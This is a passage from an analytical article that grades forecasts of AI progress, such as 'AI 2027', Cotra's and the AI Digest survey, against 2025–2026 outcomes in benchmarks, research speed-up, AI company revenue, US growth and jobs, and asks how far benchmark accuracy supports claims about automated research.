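The overall pace depends on how the group combines its predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. For the August grading, the group dropped older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the apparent catching-up may come from the change in what it counted. Coding time horizons were on schedule when compared with the group's model, but a third too slow when compared with a graph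 it had published that contained an error.

Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the benchmark scores predicted for August 2025 were not reached until September. The scenario had come out only four months before August, so a one-month delay meant progress was at about 80% of the predicted pace. Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the group's models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, one of them called many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality.

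The research speed-up is the prediction most relevant to the faster view, and in February it seemed to be the least accurate. The group graded it at 17% of the expected pace, and Second Thoughts argued that the speed-up was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low grade came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. They now thought that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had estimated, but that its contribution had grown about as fast as they expected. In the scenario, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If METR's figure of 1.7 for Anthropic is right, this prediction is now close to schedule. But the true figure could be much lower, and the evidence from OpenAI suggests a smaller effect.

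### Revenue, growth and jobs

The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra's forecast was similarly low, at about $17 billion.

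Cotra then forecast $110 billion for December 2026, which may also prove too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), and Anthropic's was already approaching $45 billion in May. In "AI 2027", the leading company reaches $55 billion in revenue and a market value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's share price on 4 December implied a value of about $2.2 trillion.

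Some revenue forecasts were too high. In his 2024 essays "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found that revenue in spring 2026 was well below that, at about $60 billion on the most generous estimate.

Forecasts of modest effects on the wider economy have done well. In December 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 90% chance that US output in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5% higher than a year earlier. His forecast appeared in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). At first sight it looks wrong, because output grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in that quarter, as reported by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But Lee's forecast covered a whole year, including a quarter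 with growth of 0.2% and one with 2.2%. The third quarter's rate was the fastest in three years, so the remaining quarter cannot have exceeded 4.3%. Growth over the year was therefore at most

(0.2 + 4.3 + 2.2 + 4.3) / 4 ≈ 2.8%

AI did contribute to the strong third quarter. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that companies' equipment spending rose at an annualised rate of 21.8%, and that business investment, mostly related to AI, helped push up the growth estimate. This growth comes from building AI, so it is only weak evidence that using AI makes workers more productive. Lee also gave a 75% chance that five large technology companies would make over $500 billion in capital investments in 2026, and they passed that total within nine months.

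Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate makes the job market look better than it is, because 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Investment in AI has increased hiring in factories and construction. This evidence contradicts forecasts of mass unemployment by now, but it doesn't rule out the losses among young office workers described earlier.

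### Abilities early, economic effects late?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines. The record supports this for jobs and economic growth but not for revenue, which rose faster than even most optimists expected. Second Thoughts points out, however, that revenue is still lower than benchmark scores would suggest. This fits Ramez Naam's finding that agents do much worse on company work than on tests.

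Each of the three views has been right about something:

| View | Abilities | Research speed | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Somewhat too fast on coding | Near schedule at Anthropic, if METR is right | About right on revenue; its dramatic growth is not due until 2027 |
| Mainstream | Too slow on mathematics | Right that AI would help while people still directed the work | Right that daily life would change slowly |
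| Slower | Too slow on coding agents | Few numerical forecasts to check | Right so far on jobs and growth |

### Memorable forecasts and vague questions

People remember vivid forecasts that prove fairly accurate, such as Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", and forget the rest. If a hundred people write detailed scenarios, a few will probably be that accurate by luck, and their writers will become famous for them.

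AI Digest's survey for 2025 is a fairer test because it scored everyone who took part. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 and two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These are good results, but the group listed only staff who agreed to be named. Kokotajlo and one of these colleagues made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

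Publishing every past prediction also prevents forecasters from showing only their successes. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether that is a good record, because getting half right takes more skill when the predictions are bold than when they are safe.

Vague wording makes other forecasts hard to score. When Cotra decided that AI could now write a paper for a top mathematics journal, critics replied that it could find the proof but not explain it well enough. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) included a prediction that a major AI company would go public and US growth would rise. The first part came true in November, but whether the second did depends on which quarters one compares. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* uses labels such as "On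 Track" and "Emerging", which require a judgement about events that have not happened yet.

### Do good benchmark forecasts support claims about automated research?

A good record of predicting benchmark scores is only weak evidence for the faster view. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters can expect the same scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. The 2022 tournament likewise showed no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

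METR designed RE-Bench to measure AI research skills, and by the end of 2025 the best model had beaten its human reference solutions. Yet a year later, people still provided most of the important ideas at AI companies. The benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while a company's research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once. Participants in METR's pilot study had anticipated this, saying that superhuman scores on RE-Bench would hardly change their forecasts of an acceleration.

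Direct forecasts of automated research are better tests, but only if they are confident enough for events to count against them. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. That has not happened, but this doesn't count against a forecast that considered it unlikely.

The next few years will provide harder tests. In August the AI Futures Project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the pace of "AI 2027", although its members' median dates were later. The faster view also expects AI to be able to do nearly all AI research by 2029. That view will have failed by its own standard if companies race ahead and AI still cannot do this by the end of that year. If AI can, the slower view will have been wrong about research, although its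 forecast of gradual change in the rest of the economy could still come true.
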